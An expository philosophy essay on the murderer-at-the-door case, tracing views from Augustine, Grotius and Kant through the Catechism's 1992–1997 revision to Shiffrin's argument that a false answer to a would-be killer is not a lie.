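# The murderer at the door and the claim that a false answer to him is not a lie

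## The case and three ways to judge the false answer

The murderer at the door is a problem case in moral philosophy, and the usual test for any strict rule against lying. A man who means to kill someone asks a householder whether his victim is in the house. The householder believes the victim is inside but says he is not. Most people think the householder may say this, and many think he must. Philosophers disagree about why, and part of the disagreement is over whether he has told a lie that the emergency justifies or said something false that is not a lie. The term "false answer" leaves that question open. The American philosopher Seana Shiffrin gives the most developed case that the false answer is not a lie in her book *Speech Matters* (2014). On her account, the murderer's purpose suspends the ordinary expectation that people speak sincerely, much as the stage suspends it for an actor.

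### Constant's charge and Kant's reply

The case became famous through an exchange in 1797. In *Des réactions politiques*, the political writer Benjamin Constant attacked an unnamed "German philosopher" for teaching that it would be a crime to lie to murderers who ask whether the friend they are chasing has taken refuge in your house. Constant wrote that such a strict duty of truthfulness would make society impossible, but he thought society would also collapse without the duty. He therefore wanted an "intermediate principle", a rule for applying the general duty. He argued that a duty in one person corresponds to a right in another, so a speaker owes the truth only to people who have a right to it. Nobody, he held, has a right to a truth that harms others, so the murderer has no right to a true answer.

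Immanuel Kant took the remark to be about him and replied the same year, in the essay *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. He defended the position without exceptions, although he had not defended it in print before, as Jens Timmermann (2025) points out in the *Introduction* to a book on the essay. Constant's phrase "a right to the truth" made no sense to him, because whether a statement is true does not depend on anyone's will, so truth is not something one can grant to one person and refuse to another. A speaker does control his truthfulness, meaning whether he says what he believes.

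Kant's answer is narrower than its reputation suggests, because he discusses only statements that the speaker cannot avoid, where the householder has to say yes or no. Helga Varden (2010), in *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door*, shows that this condition rules out responses that sympathetic readers like to suggest, such as telling the murderer to go away, or admitting that the victim is inside and barring the door. The householder also cannot plead that he does not strictly know where the victim is, because truthfulness requires him to say what he believes to the best of his knowledge.

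Kant holds that the false answer wrongs mankind, not the murderer. He grants that it does the murderer no wrong, since the murderer has no right to compel the householder to speak. But someone who lies does what he can to make declarations in general "find no credit", and all rights that rest on contract would then lose their force. Kant calls this doing wrong "formally" and not "materially". Carmen Sánchez Polo (2026), in *Between formal wrongs and fatal truths*, explains that a material wrong violates an individual's right, while a formal wrong undermines the conditions under which anyone can have rights. Constant and Kant therefore agree that the murderer has no complaint, but disagree about whether that is enough to make the false answer permissible.

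Readers have found Kant's view of blame the hardest part to forgive. Suppose the householder says no, but the victim has slipped out unnoticed, and the murderer leaves and meets him outside. Kant holds the householder answerable for the death, even before a court. If the householder had said yes, neighbours might have caught the murderer during the search, and the law could not have faulted the householder whatever happened. Varden takes the references to courts seriously and reads the essay as legal philosophy about how a just state should treat such cases. She concludes that Kant's theory imposes no duty to refrain from lying to Nazi officers, who on her reading did not represent a public authority. Timmermann agrees that the essay is about law but doubts that this rescues Kant, because what law in Kant's sense forbids is also morally forbidden overall, and Kant was just as strict about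 lying in his ethics.

The appeal to mankind is weak as it stands, since it is hard to believe that anyone would trust contracts less after hearing that a householder had misled a killer. But Kant was making a claim about duty rather than a prediction. He thought that a person who even asks permission to consider possible exceptions has stopped treating truthfulness as a duty and is already potentially a liar. Anyone who wants to approve the false answer and keep a strict rule therefore has to do so without seeming to ask for an exception.

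### An older example, with no door in it

Neither Constant nor Kant mentions a door. Timmermann, who would like to drop the name "murderer at the door", notes that the murderer and the man he questions could just as well meet in the street or inside the house. The example is also older than both Constant and Kant. In the Book of Joshua, Rahab hides two Israelite spies in Jericho and tells the king's soldiers that they have already left. Xenophon thought that a general who deceives the enemy acts justly.

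The version with a fugitive, a pursuer and a person who knows the hiding place goes back to Augustine's *On Lying*, from about 395. Augustine tells of Firmus, a bishop of Thagaste in North Africa, who was hiding a man when the emperor's officers came for him. Firmus replied that he could neither lie nor betray the man. He kept to this under torture, and the emperor was so impressed that he pardoned the fugitive. Augustine admired Firmus but saw that a more specific question would be harder to withstand. If the officers ask whether the man is in this particular place, silence or a refusal to answer gives him away. Augustine's advice was to say, "I know where he is, but I will never show." Kant's version rules out this reply because the person must answer yes or no.

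By the eighteenth century most writers were less strict. Timmermann quotes a remark by Samuel Johnson, from Boswell's biography, that you may tell a murderer something untrue about which way a man has gone, because you already have an obligation not to betray the man. Constant argued instead that the murderer has no right to demand the truth.

Timmermann's *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (2025) shows that the traditional pursuer is open about his purpose and carries a weapon. Modern retellings often give him a polite manner and a cover story, but in a children's story of 1792 a captain storms into a room, sword in hand, looking for a servant who he thinks has stolen his dog. An anonymous follower of Kant, writing before Kant's own essay, described a stranger with a drawn sword, "snorting with anger and vengefulness". The householder cannot simply keep quiet, because the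 armed pursuer will kill him too.

Whether the murderer is open about his intentions also affects the arguments. Some defenders of the false answer say that he may not complain of deception because he is himself deceiving the householder about his intentions. Timmermann objects that this would license lying to a devious murderer but not to an honest one, which seems the wrong place to draw the line. An open murderer also has some reason to doubt whatever he hears, since he knows that the householder knows his intentions, while a disguised murderer has no such reason. The Göttingen theologian Johann David Michaelis even recommended telling the open murderer the truth, expecting him to take it for a lie. An argument that the ordinary expectation of sincerity has lapsed may therefore fit the open murderer better than the disguised one.

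### Lying, deceiving and the presumption of sincerity

To deceive someone is to cause him to hold a false belief, by words or other means. A lie is an assertion that the speaker presents as his belief but does not believe. The two usually go together, but either can occur without the other, and *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives a good example of each case.

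John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him last night. Mary means to deceive John, and she succeeds if he concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, but she has not lied. In a second case, a witness swears in court that a violent defendant is innocent because he fears that the defendant's associates will otherwise kill him. The evidence of guilt is overwhelming, and the witness neither expects nor wants anyone to believe him. Many philosophers say that he has lied, even though he deceives nobody.

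That second example is contested. The most widely accepted definition of lying requires an intention that the hearer believe the falsehood, and on that definition the frightened witness does not lie. Shiffrin sides with those who drop the requirement. The encyclopedia also gives an argument that testimony under threat of violent death may not be a genuine assertion, whatever the witness intends. If that is right, the threat from the murderer's sword might be enough to keep the householder's false answer from being a lie. The argument would not apply to a householder who faces no threat himself and answers falsely only to protect his friend.

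The householder, unlike the witness, wants his hearer to believe him, so the claim that his answer is not a lie cannot mean that it is not deceptive. In Shiffrin's version, the claim rests instead on the presumption of sincerity, the default moral expectation that people believe what they seriously assert. For example, a traveller who asks a stranger the way to the station takes the answer as a report of what the stranger thinks, without first investigating the stranger's character, and has a grievance if it was not. Shiffrin (2019), in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, stresses that people need to be able to rely on one another's words in this way even during a conflict, since otherwise only force could end it.

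The presumption does not hold in some settings. When an actor playing Macbeth says he has done the deed, the audience does not take him to be confessing to murder. Augustine set jokes aside at the start of his treatise for a similar reason, because the joker's tone and mood make it clear that he does not mean to deceive. Neither speaker lies, because neither offers his words as a report of what he believes.

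Unlike the householder, the actor and the joker are not trying to fool anyone. But an actor might deliver a line about his life being too short in order to make the audience believe that he himself is dying. The traditional definition counts this as a lie. Philosophers who hold that every lie is an assertion disagree, because a line in a play is not an assertion, even when the actor uses it to deceive. They can still blame him for the deception. If the householder's answer is not a lie, he must be in a similar position, in that he benefits from being believed in a situation where, morally speaking, he was not giving his word. Whether a conversation with a murderer can be such a situation is much less clear than it is for a play, which the audience has chosen to watch as a performance.

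### Three verdicts

One verdict is that the false answer is a lie and wrong. Augustine, Thomas Aquinas and Kant held this view, and it still has defenders. It does not require the householder to hand over the victim. Most defenders would have him refuse to speak and accept the consequences, as Firmus did. The verdict becomes very hard to accept only under Kant's condition that the householder must answer yes or no.

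A second verdict is that the false answer is a lie but a justified one. John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Sissela Bok hold this view, as do most laypeople. The encyclopedia lists Constant with them, and he does use the French word for a lie, but other writers have started from his premise that the murderer has no right to the truth and concluded that the false answer is not a lie. Robert Mark Simpson, in a review of *Speech Matters*, gives the modern version of the view, in which the reasons not to trick murderers are real but *pro tanto*, meaning that they count for something and that stronger reasons can override them in an emergency.

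The third verdict is that the false answer is not a lie. The seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius based this on the hearer's rights, the American philosopher Alan Donagan on the speaker's lack of freedom, and Shiffrin on the suspension of the presumption of truthfulness. Bok objects to Grotius and Donagan that surely one can lie to a would-be murderer.

People who call the false answer a justified lie and people who deny that it is a lie would have the householder say the same words, but their disagreement determines whether a ban on lying can be absolute. If the answer is a justified lie, the ban has at least one exception, and the next question is what else might outweigh it. The ban survives intact if the answer is not a lie, and the householder may still protect his friend. This matters greatly to anyone who thinks, as Shiffrin does, that the rule must not bend. But it also raises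 a suspicion of cheating, since any rule can be exceptionless if its defenders are free to redefine whatever breaks it. Critics of Grotius's kind of definition have complained that it is morally lax because it allows deceptions that deserve blame. To answer the suspicion, defenders need a ground for the suspension that is independent of the wish to save the rule.

The verdicts also have different implications for what the householder owes the murderer afterwards. A reason can be outweighed and still count for something. If the householder lied, then, it makes sense to ask whether he owes the man an explanation, or even an apology, once the police have disarmed him. If he did not lie, he may have nothing to make good. Adam Smith considered a similar question about a traveller who promises money to a highwayman in fear of his life. Smith thought it would be absurd for a court to enforce the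 promise, but that by common sentiment "some regard" was due to it. Shiffrin denies that the false answer is a lie, but she thinks the householder still has an obligation to the murderer, who keeps a claim not to be misled about how he might make amends and return to the moral community.

How far the householder may go in deceiving the murderer depends on why the false answer is permitted. If it is a justified lie, the limit depends on the stakes. When a life is at risk and only an elaborate story will save it, he may tell the story, pretend to be the murderer's friend, or invent a punishment that frightens him off. If the answer is not a lie, the limit depends on what suspended the presumption. If the murderer has forfeited his claim to sincere speech, the suspension could cover everything anyone says to him. Shiffrin rejects that ground. She argues that the householder could not ethically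 reveal the victim's whereabouts because doing so would make him complicit in the crime, and this reason covers little beyond the whereabouts themselves. Simpson reports that she would not let the householder volunteer an elaborate fiction or act the part of an accomplice. On her view, the householder has not lied, but he may say less to save his friend than someone who admits to lying and justifies it by the emergency.

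## Older arguments that a false word to a wrongdoer is not a lie

On the oldest definitions of lying, the householder lies. Augustine wrote, in a sentence quoted in The Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, that a lie consists in speaking a falsehood with the intention of deceiving. Thomas Aquinas emphasized the conflict between speech and thought. He thought the Latin word for a lie, *mendacium*, apt because it suggests *contra mentem dicitur*, "said contrary to the mind", as Jessica Pepp notes in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think*. On this view, which Pepp traces back to Augustine, a statement need not be false to be a lie. The householder lies in saying the victim is out even if the victim has left through a back window without the householder knowing.

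Neither definition depends on who the listener is, so speaking against one's mind to a killer is as much a lie as doing so to a friend. Augustine accepted this and condemned both, although Timmermann points out that Augustine did not think all lies equally sinful.

Someone who wants to keep the ban on lying and still approve of the false answer can argue that saying something one does not believe is a lie only if it violates a right of the listener. If the listener never had that right, or has lost it, the same words spoken with the same intention are not a lie. Whether this works depends largely on what the listener is supposed to have a right to.

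### Grotius and the liberty of judgement

Hugo Grotius developed this argument in 1625, in a chapter on ruses in war in *De Jure Belli ac Pacis Libri Tres* (*On the Law of War and Peace*). He begins with a disagreement between Augustine and many verses of Scripture, which condemn falsehood without exception, and Plato, Xenophon, Quintilian and nearly all the early Christian writers before Augustine, who allow it in some cases. Grotius hopes to reconcile them by "a wider or more strict interpretation of the meaning of falsehood". In the wide sense, a person speaks falsely when his words can only be understood to mean something different from what he thinks. In the strict sense, which covers only the forbidden kind, his words must also conflict with an "existing and continuing right" of the person he addresses. An older, abridged translation of the chapter, *What is Lawful in War*, uses "lie"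 for the strict sense, which makes it clearer that Grotius is redefining lying.

The right he has in mind is "liberty of judgement", which he says speakers owe to the people they converse with "as if by some tacit agreement". People took on this obligation when they began to use speech, because speech would have been useless without it. It does not require anyone to share information, since silence leaves the listener as free as before to make up his own mind, while a false answer interferes with how he does so.

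The right must be in force when the words are spoken. Grotius compares it to a debt, which ends if the creditor releases the debtor or if a condition attached to it lapses. The right must also belong to the person addressed, just as only a party to a contract can be wronged under it.

In some cases the hearer never had a right that a false word could violate. Infants and insane people have no liberty of judgement, so false words do them no wrong in that respect. An eavesdropper was never part of the conversation, and if he draws a false conclusion from it, that is his own fault. The standard modern definition of lying gives much the same results without mentioning rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the definition requires a statement to an addressee whom the speaker thinks capable of understanding it, so nobody can lie to an infant, or to police officers who are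 tapping the telephone.

In other cases the listener had the right but has lost it. He may have agreed to hear something false, or the speaker may reasonably presume that he would agree. Grotius's example is Arria, a Roman who hid from her sick husband that their son had died. A ruler's superior right over his subjects can also remove the listener's right. By this reasoning, Joseph, governing Egypt in the king's place, did not lie when he accused his brothers of spying, nor did Solomon when he threatened to kill a child to find out who its mother was. Finally, another right may override the listener's if the common judgement of mankind holds it to be "much more cogent".

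Grotius writes that it is "perhaps" permissible to say what is false when nothing else will save an innocent life and turn someone away from a wicked crime. The older translation omits the "perhaps", which makes him sound more certain than he was. He does not say what removes the would-be murderer's right to sincere speech. Of the grounds he lists, only an opposing right fits, and the obvious candidate is the victim's right to live. If so, the murderer loses his right because of the victim's right and not because he is wicked. Grotius reasons the same way about self-defence earlier in the chapter. A person may use force to save his life even against an attacker who has done nothing wrong, because the right comes from nature and not from the attacker's guilt. The forfeiture argument differs in holding that the murderer loses his claim to sincere speech through his own wrongdoing.

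Grotius also sets limits. A promise gives the listener a new right, and it binds even between enemies. An oath binds the speaker to God, whatever the listener deserves. So if the murderer makes the householder swear that the house is empty, the householder can no longer use Grotius's argument to justify a false answer. Even where Grotius permits false speech, he thinks it nobler, and more fitting for Christians, to avoid it.

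Grotius was arguing against theologians who followed Augustine's strict rule but had found a way round it, the silent addition. When the murderer asks where the victim is, the householder says "I do not know" and adds in his mind "so as to tell you". Grotius thought this worse than openly allowing some false statements, because with such additions anyone who affirms something could equally be denying it. He had a point, because nobody can check what a speaker silently adds. His own test depends on the listener's standing and the danger to the victim, which other people can debate.

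### Kant's robber

Kant once held a view close to this one. According to Timmermann (2025), in *Kant's Duties of Truthfulness*, Kant's lectures of the 1770s treated lying as wrong because it broke a tacit social contract that existed to let people exchange information. Early modern writers distinguished a *falsiloquium*, a false statement that might be innocent, from a *mendacium*, a lie in the full sense. Timmermann finds Kant endorsing this distinction in the same lectures.

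Kant's example was a robber who takes a man by the throat and demands to know where he keeps his money. Kant held that the man may answer falsely, and that his answer is a *falsiloquium* rather than a lie, because the robber has no right to demand the truth and knows well that his victim will not tell it if he can help it. The second reason concerns what the robber can expect to hear, so it does not depend on a right to the truth. It applies much better to an open pursuer than to a disguised one.

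Kant then considered a harder case, in which the man announces that he will now tell the truth and still answers falsely. Kant held that the man does the robber no injustice, and the robber cannot complain, but that the man is still a liar because he has acted against the right of humanity. The lectures already contain the main idea of the 1797 essay, though there it applies only to someone who has solemnly offered his word.

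Kant later gave up the distinction because he changed his mind about whom the duty is owed to. By the 1790s, Timmermann explains, he regarded truthfulness in ethics as a duty that speakers owe to themselves. The robber's conduct cannot release a speaker from this duty, because it was never owed to the robber. Grotius had made the same point about oaths, which bind the speaker to God. The change also made the duty rank higher, since Kant's *Lectures on Ethics* had already placed duties to oneself above those that arise from other people's rights.

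In his legal argument of 1797, Kant removed the listener from the definition of a lie in another way. The jurists defined a lie as a false statement that harms another person. Kant replied that the clause about harm was unnecessary, because a lie always injures someone, if only mankind in general.

It is debatable how completely Kant abandoned the distinction. Timmermann finds that the later publications reject it, but also that the 1797 essay conflicts with the *Doctrine of Right*, which Kant published the same year. Allen Wood argues in *Kantian Ethics* that Kant uses "lie" as a technical term for an intentionally untruthful statement that is contrary to duty, especially a duty of right. On that reading, lies are always wrong by definition, but this doesn't settle whether a given false statement is a lie.

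Kant's change of mind also does little to refute his earlier view. Timmermann calls the argument from the injury to mankind "woefully inadequate philosophically", and traces it to a pamphlet that Michaelis published at Göttingen in 1750. The essay gives a reader who finds that argument equally weak no reason to think that the man with the robber's hand at his throat is a liar.

### The Catechism's clause and the nosy neighbour

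The Catholic Church adopted a rights-based definition of lying in 1992 and dropped it five years later. In the first edition of the Catechism, paragraph 2483 said that to lie is to speak or act against the truth in order to mislead "someone who has the right to know the truth". The murderer has no right to know where his victim is, so by this definition the false answer is not a lie. In September 1997 the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *List of Catechism Changes* (1997) brought the English text into line with the official Latin. The definition now ends "in order to lead someone into error" and doesn't mention rights. The summary in paragraph 2508 also changed, from deceiving "the neighbor who has the right to the truth", as IntraText reproduces the first edition, to deceiving "one's neighbor".

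*Catéchisme de l'église catholique*, a Swiss university handout that sets the two French editions side by side, shows the same clause in 1992 and the same cut in 1997, so the clause was not a mistake by the English translators. The US bishops' *Catechism of the Catholic Church* has the revised wording, while the Holy See's English web page still has the old one.

The Congregation's list gives no reason for the change. Catholic Exchange, a popular website, reports that the clause had proved confusing. That is understandable, because the paragraph just before it quotes Augustine's definition, which has no such limit, and two paragraphs later the Catechism condemns lying "by its very nature". The first edition therefore contained both a strict and a lenient definition and left unclear which one the condemnation applied to. Under the revised text, the householder's false answer is a lie and therefore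 wrong, although paragraph 2484 still lets the gravity of a lie vary with the circumstances and the speaker's intentions.

The Catechism still refers to a right to know the truth. Under paragraph 2489, which the revision left unchanged, nobody has to reveal the truth to someone who has no right to know it, so a person may stay silent or use discreet language. The 1992 definition was a much bigger concession because it also excused false statements to someone without that right.

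The 1992 wording creates a much bigger exemption, which also covers false answers to people who are merely nosy. Suppose a neighbour asks a woman whether she is pregnant. She is, but she has not told her family yet, so she says no. The neighbour had no right to know, so by this definition the woman has not lied. Nor has anyone who gives a false answer to a prying question about his salary, illness or marriage. Many of these answers are forgivable, but people who forgive them normally think of them as small lies. If the neighbour finds out, she can fairly object that the woman could have told her to mind her own business. If the false answer was never a lie, it is hard to see why the woman should have preferred a polite refusal.

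The neighbour has no right to be told, but she may still have a right not to be misled by anyone who chooses to answer her. The 1992 wording does not distinguish these two rights. Grotius does, because he holds that the liberty of judgement belongs to everyone with whom a speaker converses, however impertinent the question. On his account the pregnant woman has probably lied, unless her privacy counts as a much more cogent right, and few people would say that it does when she could have declined to answer. He would let her evade an unfair question with an ambiguous reply, provided that she means her words in one of their accepted senses.

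So the objection that rights-based definitions cover too much is decisive against the Catechism's old clause but much weaker against Grotius. The murderer is still a problem for him. If everyone in a conversation has the liberty of judgement, the murderer has it too, and Grotius must explain how he loses it. He answers that a stronger right opposes it. That looks very like weighing a life against a duty of truthfulness and finding that the life matters more, which is what people do who call the false answer a justified lie. The remaining difference is that an outweighed duty may leave something owing, as a cancelled debt does not. Grotius therefore needs a reason to think that the stronger right cancels the murderer's claim and does not just defeat it on this occasion, and his comparison with a debt does not provide one.

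His definition is also too permissive in other cases. He lets someone with a superior right speak falsely "either for his own or for the public good", so a king who deceives his subjects for his own advantage may not be lying to them, which is harder to accept than what the pregnant woman said over the fence.

The forfeiture argument would distinguish the murderer from the neighbour more clearly, since he is planning a killing and she is only being rude. But Shiffrin rejects that argument and looks for another way to distinguish them.

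### Pruss on what the words mean

In *Lying, Deception and Kant*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2001) argues that lying is always wrong because it betrays the listener's trust, not because it violates the listener's rights. On his account, anyone who asserts something vouches for it and so invites trust. A liar betrays the trust he invites, even when the listener is vicious, and Pruss calls this a kind of treason. He does not object to other ways of deceiving a killer. For example, a woman running from a murderer might drop her handkerchief and leave footprints on the left-hand road, then slip away to the right. The murderer who follows the false trail is relying on a generalisation about footprints, not trusting her, so he has no ground for feeling betrayed.

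For someone with these views, a spoken answer is much harder to defend than a handkerchief. In the 1999 article *Lying and Speaking Your Interlocutor's Language*, Pruss defends one by looking at what the words mean to the listener. He argues that an honest speaker should speak truly in the listener's language, which may differ from the speaker's own. Suppose a policeman of a murderous regime asks whether there are any "vermin" in the house, meaning members of a hunted minority. If the meaning of his word includes the regime's claim that these people deserve to die, then it applies to nobody, and the householder who answers "None" has said something true.

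This argument easily passes the test of the nosy neighbour, because she and the pregnant woman mean the same thing by "pregnant". But it passes by covering very few cases. A murderer who asks whether Tom is upstairs uses every word just as the householder does, so answering "No" when Tom is there is simply false. Even the policeman will take "None" to tell him who is in the house, and the householder is relying on that. At best, the householder's answer is like Mary's remark about Valentino's illness, which was true but intended to mislead.

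In a later blog post, Pruss considers the bolder view that the householder's "He's not at home" is not an assertion. He reaches it through an argument that lying is never permissible. He argues that asserting what one does not believe violates a genuine norm. If lying were sometimes permissible, it would sometimes be required, and the norm would then require a person to do wrong by refusing to lie. But no genuine norm can require anyone to do something immoral.

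Pruss worries that this proves too much. He considers a card game against a tyrant who will free some innocent prisoners if he loses and kill them if he wins. Surely one should cheat, yet cheating violates the norms of the game. Pruss answers that it stops being a game when so much is at stake, so a player who pulls a card from her sleeve is not cheating. Could the norms of assertion lapse in the same way when a life depends on the answer?

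Pruss sees the attraction, since it would save both the victim and the absolute ban, but he rejects it. A game is played for fun, and it stops being fun when lives are at risk. Property exists for the sake of life, so Aquinas could hold that its rules give way to someone in grave need. Pruss thinks assertion serves truth, so a danger to life is no reason to suspend its norms. He also finds it implausible that a man who says "He's not at home" has asserted nothing. A reader of the post objected that this assumes the point in dispute, that truth should be more demanding than life. Pruss answered that he was not ranking them, but claiming that a norm can be suspended only for the sake of the good it serves.

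That principle is weaker than it looks. An actor's lines are exempt from the ordinary norm of sincerity without anyone having to show that the performance serves truth. Unlike the householder, the actor has an audience that knows he is not speaking sincerely.

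## Shiffrin's account of lying and why the murderer's question suspends sincerity

Pruss held that a norm can lapse only for the sake of the good it serves, and he took assertion to serve truth. Shiffrin thinks it serves something broader. In *Speech Matters* she argues that people need sincere speech from one another, from enemies as much as from friends, to be moral agents at all. Her ban on lying is stricter than Grotius's because nobody loses its protection by being a bad person or a king's subject. But if the ban exists for the sake of moral agency, she can ask whether it makes sense to apply it to a question whose answer would help to kill someone.

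### Why sincere speech matters

People cannot see into one another's minds. If a guest goes quiet at dinner, her host can guess from her face that something is wrong, but he can't tell whether she is tired, offended or grieving. If she says that her brother died a year ago today, he immediately knows what he could not have learned by watching her. Shiffrin thinks that only speech gives people such precise access to one another's thoughts. Speech also carries the authority of the person whose thoughts they are, and Shiffrin calls it "the one road of authoritative access to oneself".

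Much of morality depends on this access. Helping someone properly requires knowing what she needs, and an apology is worth little to someone who cannot tell whether the speaker means it. People also have to pool what they know, because each sees only a small part of a complicated world, and they learn from one another what morality requires. Shiffrin concludes that everyone must help maintain the conditions under which people can act as moral agents. She calls this a mandatory end, an aim nobody may drop because it is inconvenient. The presumption of sincerity follows from it. The legal scholar Hatzis (2019), in *Lying, Speech and Impersonal Harm*, notes that her presumption also includes a modest duty of accuracy, so a speaker must believe what he solemnly says and make some effort to get it right.

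On Shiffrin's account, a lie is wrong because of the principle the liar acts on. If everyone knew that people were permitted to assert what they did not believe whenever they had something to gain, listeners could no longer tell which statements reported what the speaker thought, and nothing else could replace speech in that role. Kant made a similar complaint in 1797, but he was worried about contracts and the rights that rest on them. Shiffrin is worried about whether people can know one another well enough to treat one another properly, which is much more obviously relevant to what a householder says on his doorstep.

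Shiffrin thinks people must be able to communicate reliably even with murderers. Simpson quotes her remark that people must preserve "an exit through which we could negotiate an end to conflict". A killer who is considering giving himself up, for example, has to be able to believe the person who tells him what will happen if he surrenders.

Deceiving someone without lying raises different questions, which Shiffrin finds harder. Whether a silence or a misleading truth is wrong depends partly on how the listener could be expected to take it, and partly on who was responsible for preventing the mistake. In her 2019 reply to critics, she adds that a free thinker needs privacy and control over what to reveal, so nobody has a general duty to be forthcoming. Lying concerns only how a person represents his thoughts "once one has chosen to represent" them.

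### The definition of a lie

Shiffrin's definition has three clauses. A person who intentionally asserts something to someone else lies if

1. he does not believe it,
2. he is aware that he does not believe it, and
3. he deliberately presents it in a manner or context that objectively shows an intention that the listener take it as an accurate report of what he believes.

Nothing here requires the statement to be false, and in this Shiffrin agrees with Aquinas.

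The liar also does not have to hope that anyone will believe him. Shiffrin's examples include a perjurer much like the frightened witness, and a student who tells his professor that his grandmother has died after already using that excuse an implausible number of times. The student may not expect to be believed, and may only want an excuse on the record. Shiffrin still counts his statement as a lie because he offers it as a report of what he believes, in a setting where people ought to be able to rely on such reports. She calls lies that have neither the aim nor the effect of deceiving "pure lies", and thinks they are wrong for the same main reasons as other lies.

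The householder is almost the reverse of the student. He hopes the murderer will believe him, yet if Shiffrin is right, he does not lie. He knows that he doesn't believe what he says, so his case turns on the third clause, specifically on the word "objectively". If that word refers to how a speaker looks and sounds, the householder is a liar, since he is trying to look and sound sincere. Shiffrin must instead mean what the context entitles a listener to take the words for. An actor who weeps real tears also looks sincere, but the audience isn't entitled to treat his lines as testimony.

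### Two kinds of suspended context

Shiffrin uses the term "suspended context" for a setting in which the presumption of sincerity does not hold, and she distinguishes two kinds. In an epistemic suspended context, ascertainable facts leave the listener without grounds to predict that the speaker will be sincere. In a justified suspended context, insincerity is justifiable, and both the suspension and its justification are publicly accessible.

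A play is both kinds at once, but either kind can occur without the other. If everyone in a man's village has heard him invent stories about his war service, nobody there has grounds to expect the truth when he begins another. He still ought not to tell the false story, and it is still a lie despite his reputation.

Shiffrin uses an improvisation group to show the reverse. The performers may say anything that suits the scene, so none of them has a duty to be sincere on stage. But if one of them is so unimaginative that she always draws on her own life, colleagues who know this can safely predict that what she says about her mother is what she really thinks. This is still a justified suspended context, because she would have done nothing wrong by making it all up.

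Only a justified suspension keeps a false statement from being a lie. If the listener's low expectations were enough, liars could escape the ban on lying by lying more often. This counts against Kant's early remark that the robber knows his victim will not tell the truth if he can help it. On Shiffrin's account, that fact makes the context epistemically suspended, but it does not by itself keep a false answer from being a lie. The same is true of a murderer who is open about his purpose and has good reason to doubt whatever he hears. His doubts may make the householder's false answer less likely to deceive him, but they do not keep it from being a lie.

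The murderer's question does not fit the book's description of justified suspended contexts very well. In a passage that Hatzis quotes, Shiffrin writes that these contexts "serve other valuable purposes whose achievement depends upon the presumption's suspension". Theatre and hospitality both serve such purposes. In the 2019 reply, Shiffrin explains that when people are vulnerable, as guests are, or someone who has just shared her work, the first task in the conversation is to make them feel included. More exact information can wait, and anyone who wants it can ask whether it is time to be frank.

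A conversation with a murderer has no comparable purpose. It may protect the victim, but only if the murderer doesn't notice that the presumption of truthfulness has been suspended. But the next page of the book gives a looser formula, which Simpson quotes, and which requires only "a normatively justified reason for the suspension of the presumption of truthfulness". Under that formula, the false answer has a better chance of not counting as a lie, provided that Shiffrin can say what the reason is.

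### The argument from complicity

The reason she gives is the use to which the murderer would put the answer. Scanlon (2017), in *Thinkers, Lies, and Freedom of Speech*, quotes the central sentence. In it Shiffrin says that the context between the two people is justifiably suspended "with respect to that information", because the criminal wants it in order to carry out his crime. Put step by step, with the help of what she says elsewhere, the argument is:

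1. The murderer wants to know where the victim is so that he can kill him.
2. Anyone who knows this and willingly tells him becomes complicit in the killing.
3. Nobody can have a duty to say sincerely what it would be wrong to disclose.
4. So the presumption of sincerity does not apply to what the householder says about where the victim is.

If the presumption does not apply, the murderer is not entitled to take the answer as a report of what the householder believes. The answer then does not meet the third clause of the definition, so it is not a lie.

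The claim about complicity is the most secure part of this argument. Someone who tells a burglar which week the owners will be away has helped with the burglary, just as he would have by lending a ladder. But the householder could tell the victim's sister where her brother is without doing anything wrong, so telling the murderer is wrong because of what he plans to do.

Shiffrin's argument depends on what the murderer is planning, so it does not suspend the presumption of sincerity for wrongdoers in general. If a man who killed someone last year asks the way to the station, any answer he gets should still be sincere. For the same reason, the argument has an awkward consequence for a householder who makes a mistake. Suppose the angry man at the door is the intended victim's brother, who has come to warn him, and the householder takes him for the killer and answers falsely. The brother has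 no criminal aim, so on the wording of Shiffrin's sentence nothing has suspended the presumption, and the householder has lied, though hardly anybody would blame him for it. Shiffrin could avoid this by making the suspension depend on what the householder reasonably believes, but then an innocent brother could lose his claim to sincere speech through no act of his own.

Threats also complicate the argument. Shiffrin speaks of information "the voluntary provision of which would constitute complicity", but a householder who gives up the victim with a sword at his throat has not acted voluntarily in the ordinary sense. Many people would sooner call him a second victim than an accomplice. It seems right to reply that coercion excuses his contribution to the murder without making it any less a contribution. Still, the argument is most straightforward when nobody is threatening the speaker, and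 in the traditional story the pursuer is armed.

### Why the murderer has not forfeited anything

The forfeiture argument would reach the same verdict from the murderer's wrongdoing alone. Several of Shiffrin's critics thought her own view led to that argument. In the 2019 exchange, Kate Greasley, Christopher Mills and Micah Schwartzman each asked, in different ways, why someone who violates his duties to others, especially by lying to them, should keep his claim to their truthfulness.

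In her reply, Shiffrin says that her argument does not depend on what the murderer has a right to know or on what rights he has lost. She grants that nobody owes him the information, but calls this only one piece of the argument. Nobody owes an inquisitive neighbour an account of a pregnancy either, and the mistake in the old Catechism clause was to treat that as sufficient. Shiffrin adds that the householder "could not ethically provide" what the murderer wants. The pregnant woman could tell her neighbour if she chose to, so the complicity argument gives her no excuse for a false answer, and it separates the two cases more neatly than anything in Grotius.

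Shiffrin also rejects the forfeiture argument itself, because it treats truthfulness as a resource that people may withhold from those who will not cooperate. She thinks that understanding the truth about oneself and others is part of being a moral agent, so lying to a person directly damages the moral relationship with him. If bad behaviour made such lies permissible, one person's wrongdoing would become a reason for others to break off moral relations with him, which she calls "an unconscionable remedy". In her view, people are owed respect because they are capable of acting morally, and a murderer still has that capacity when he misuses it.

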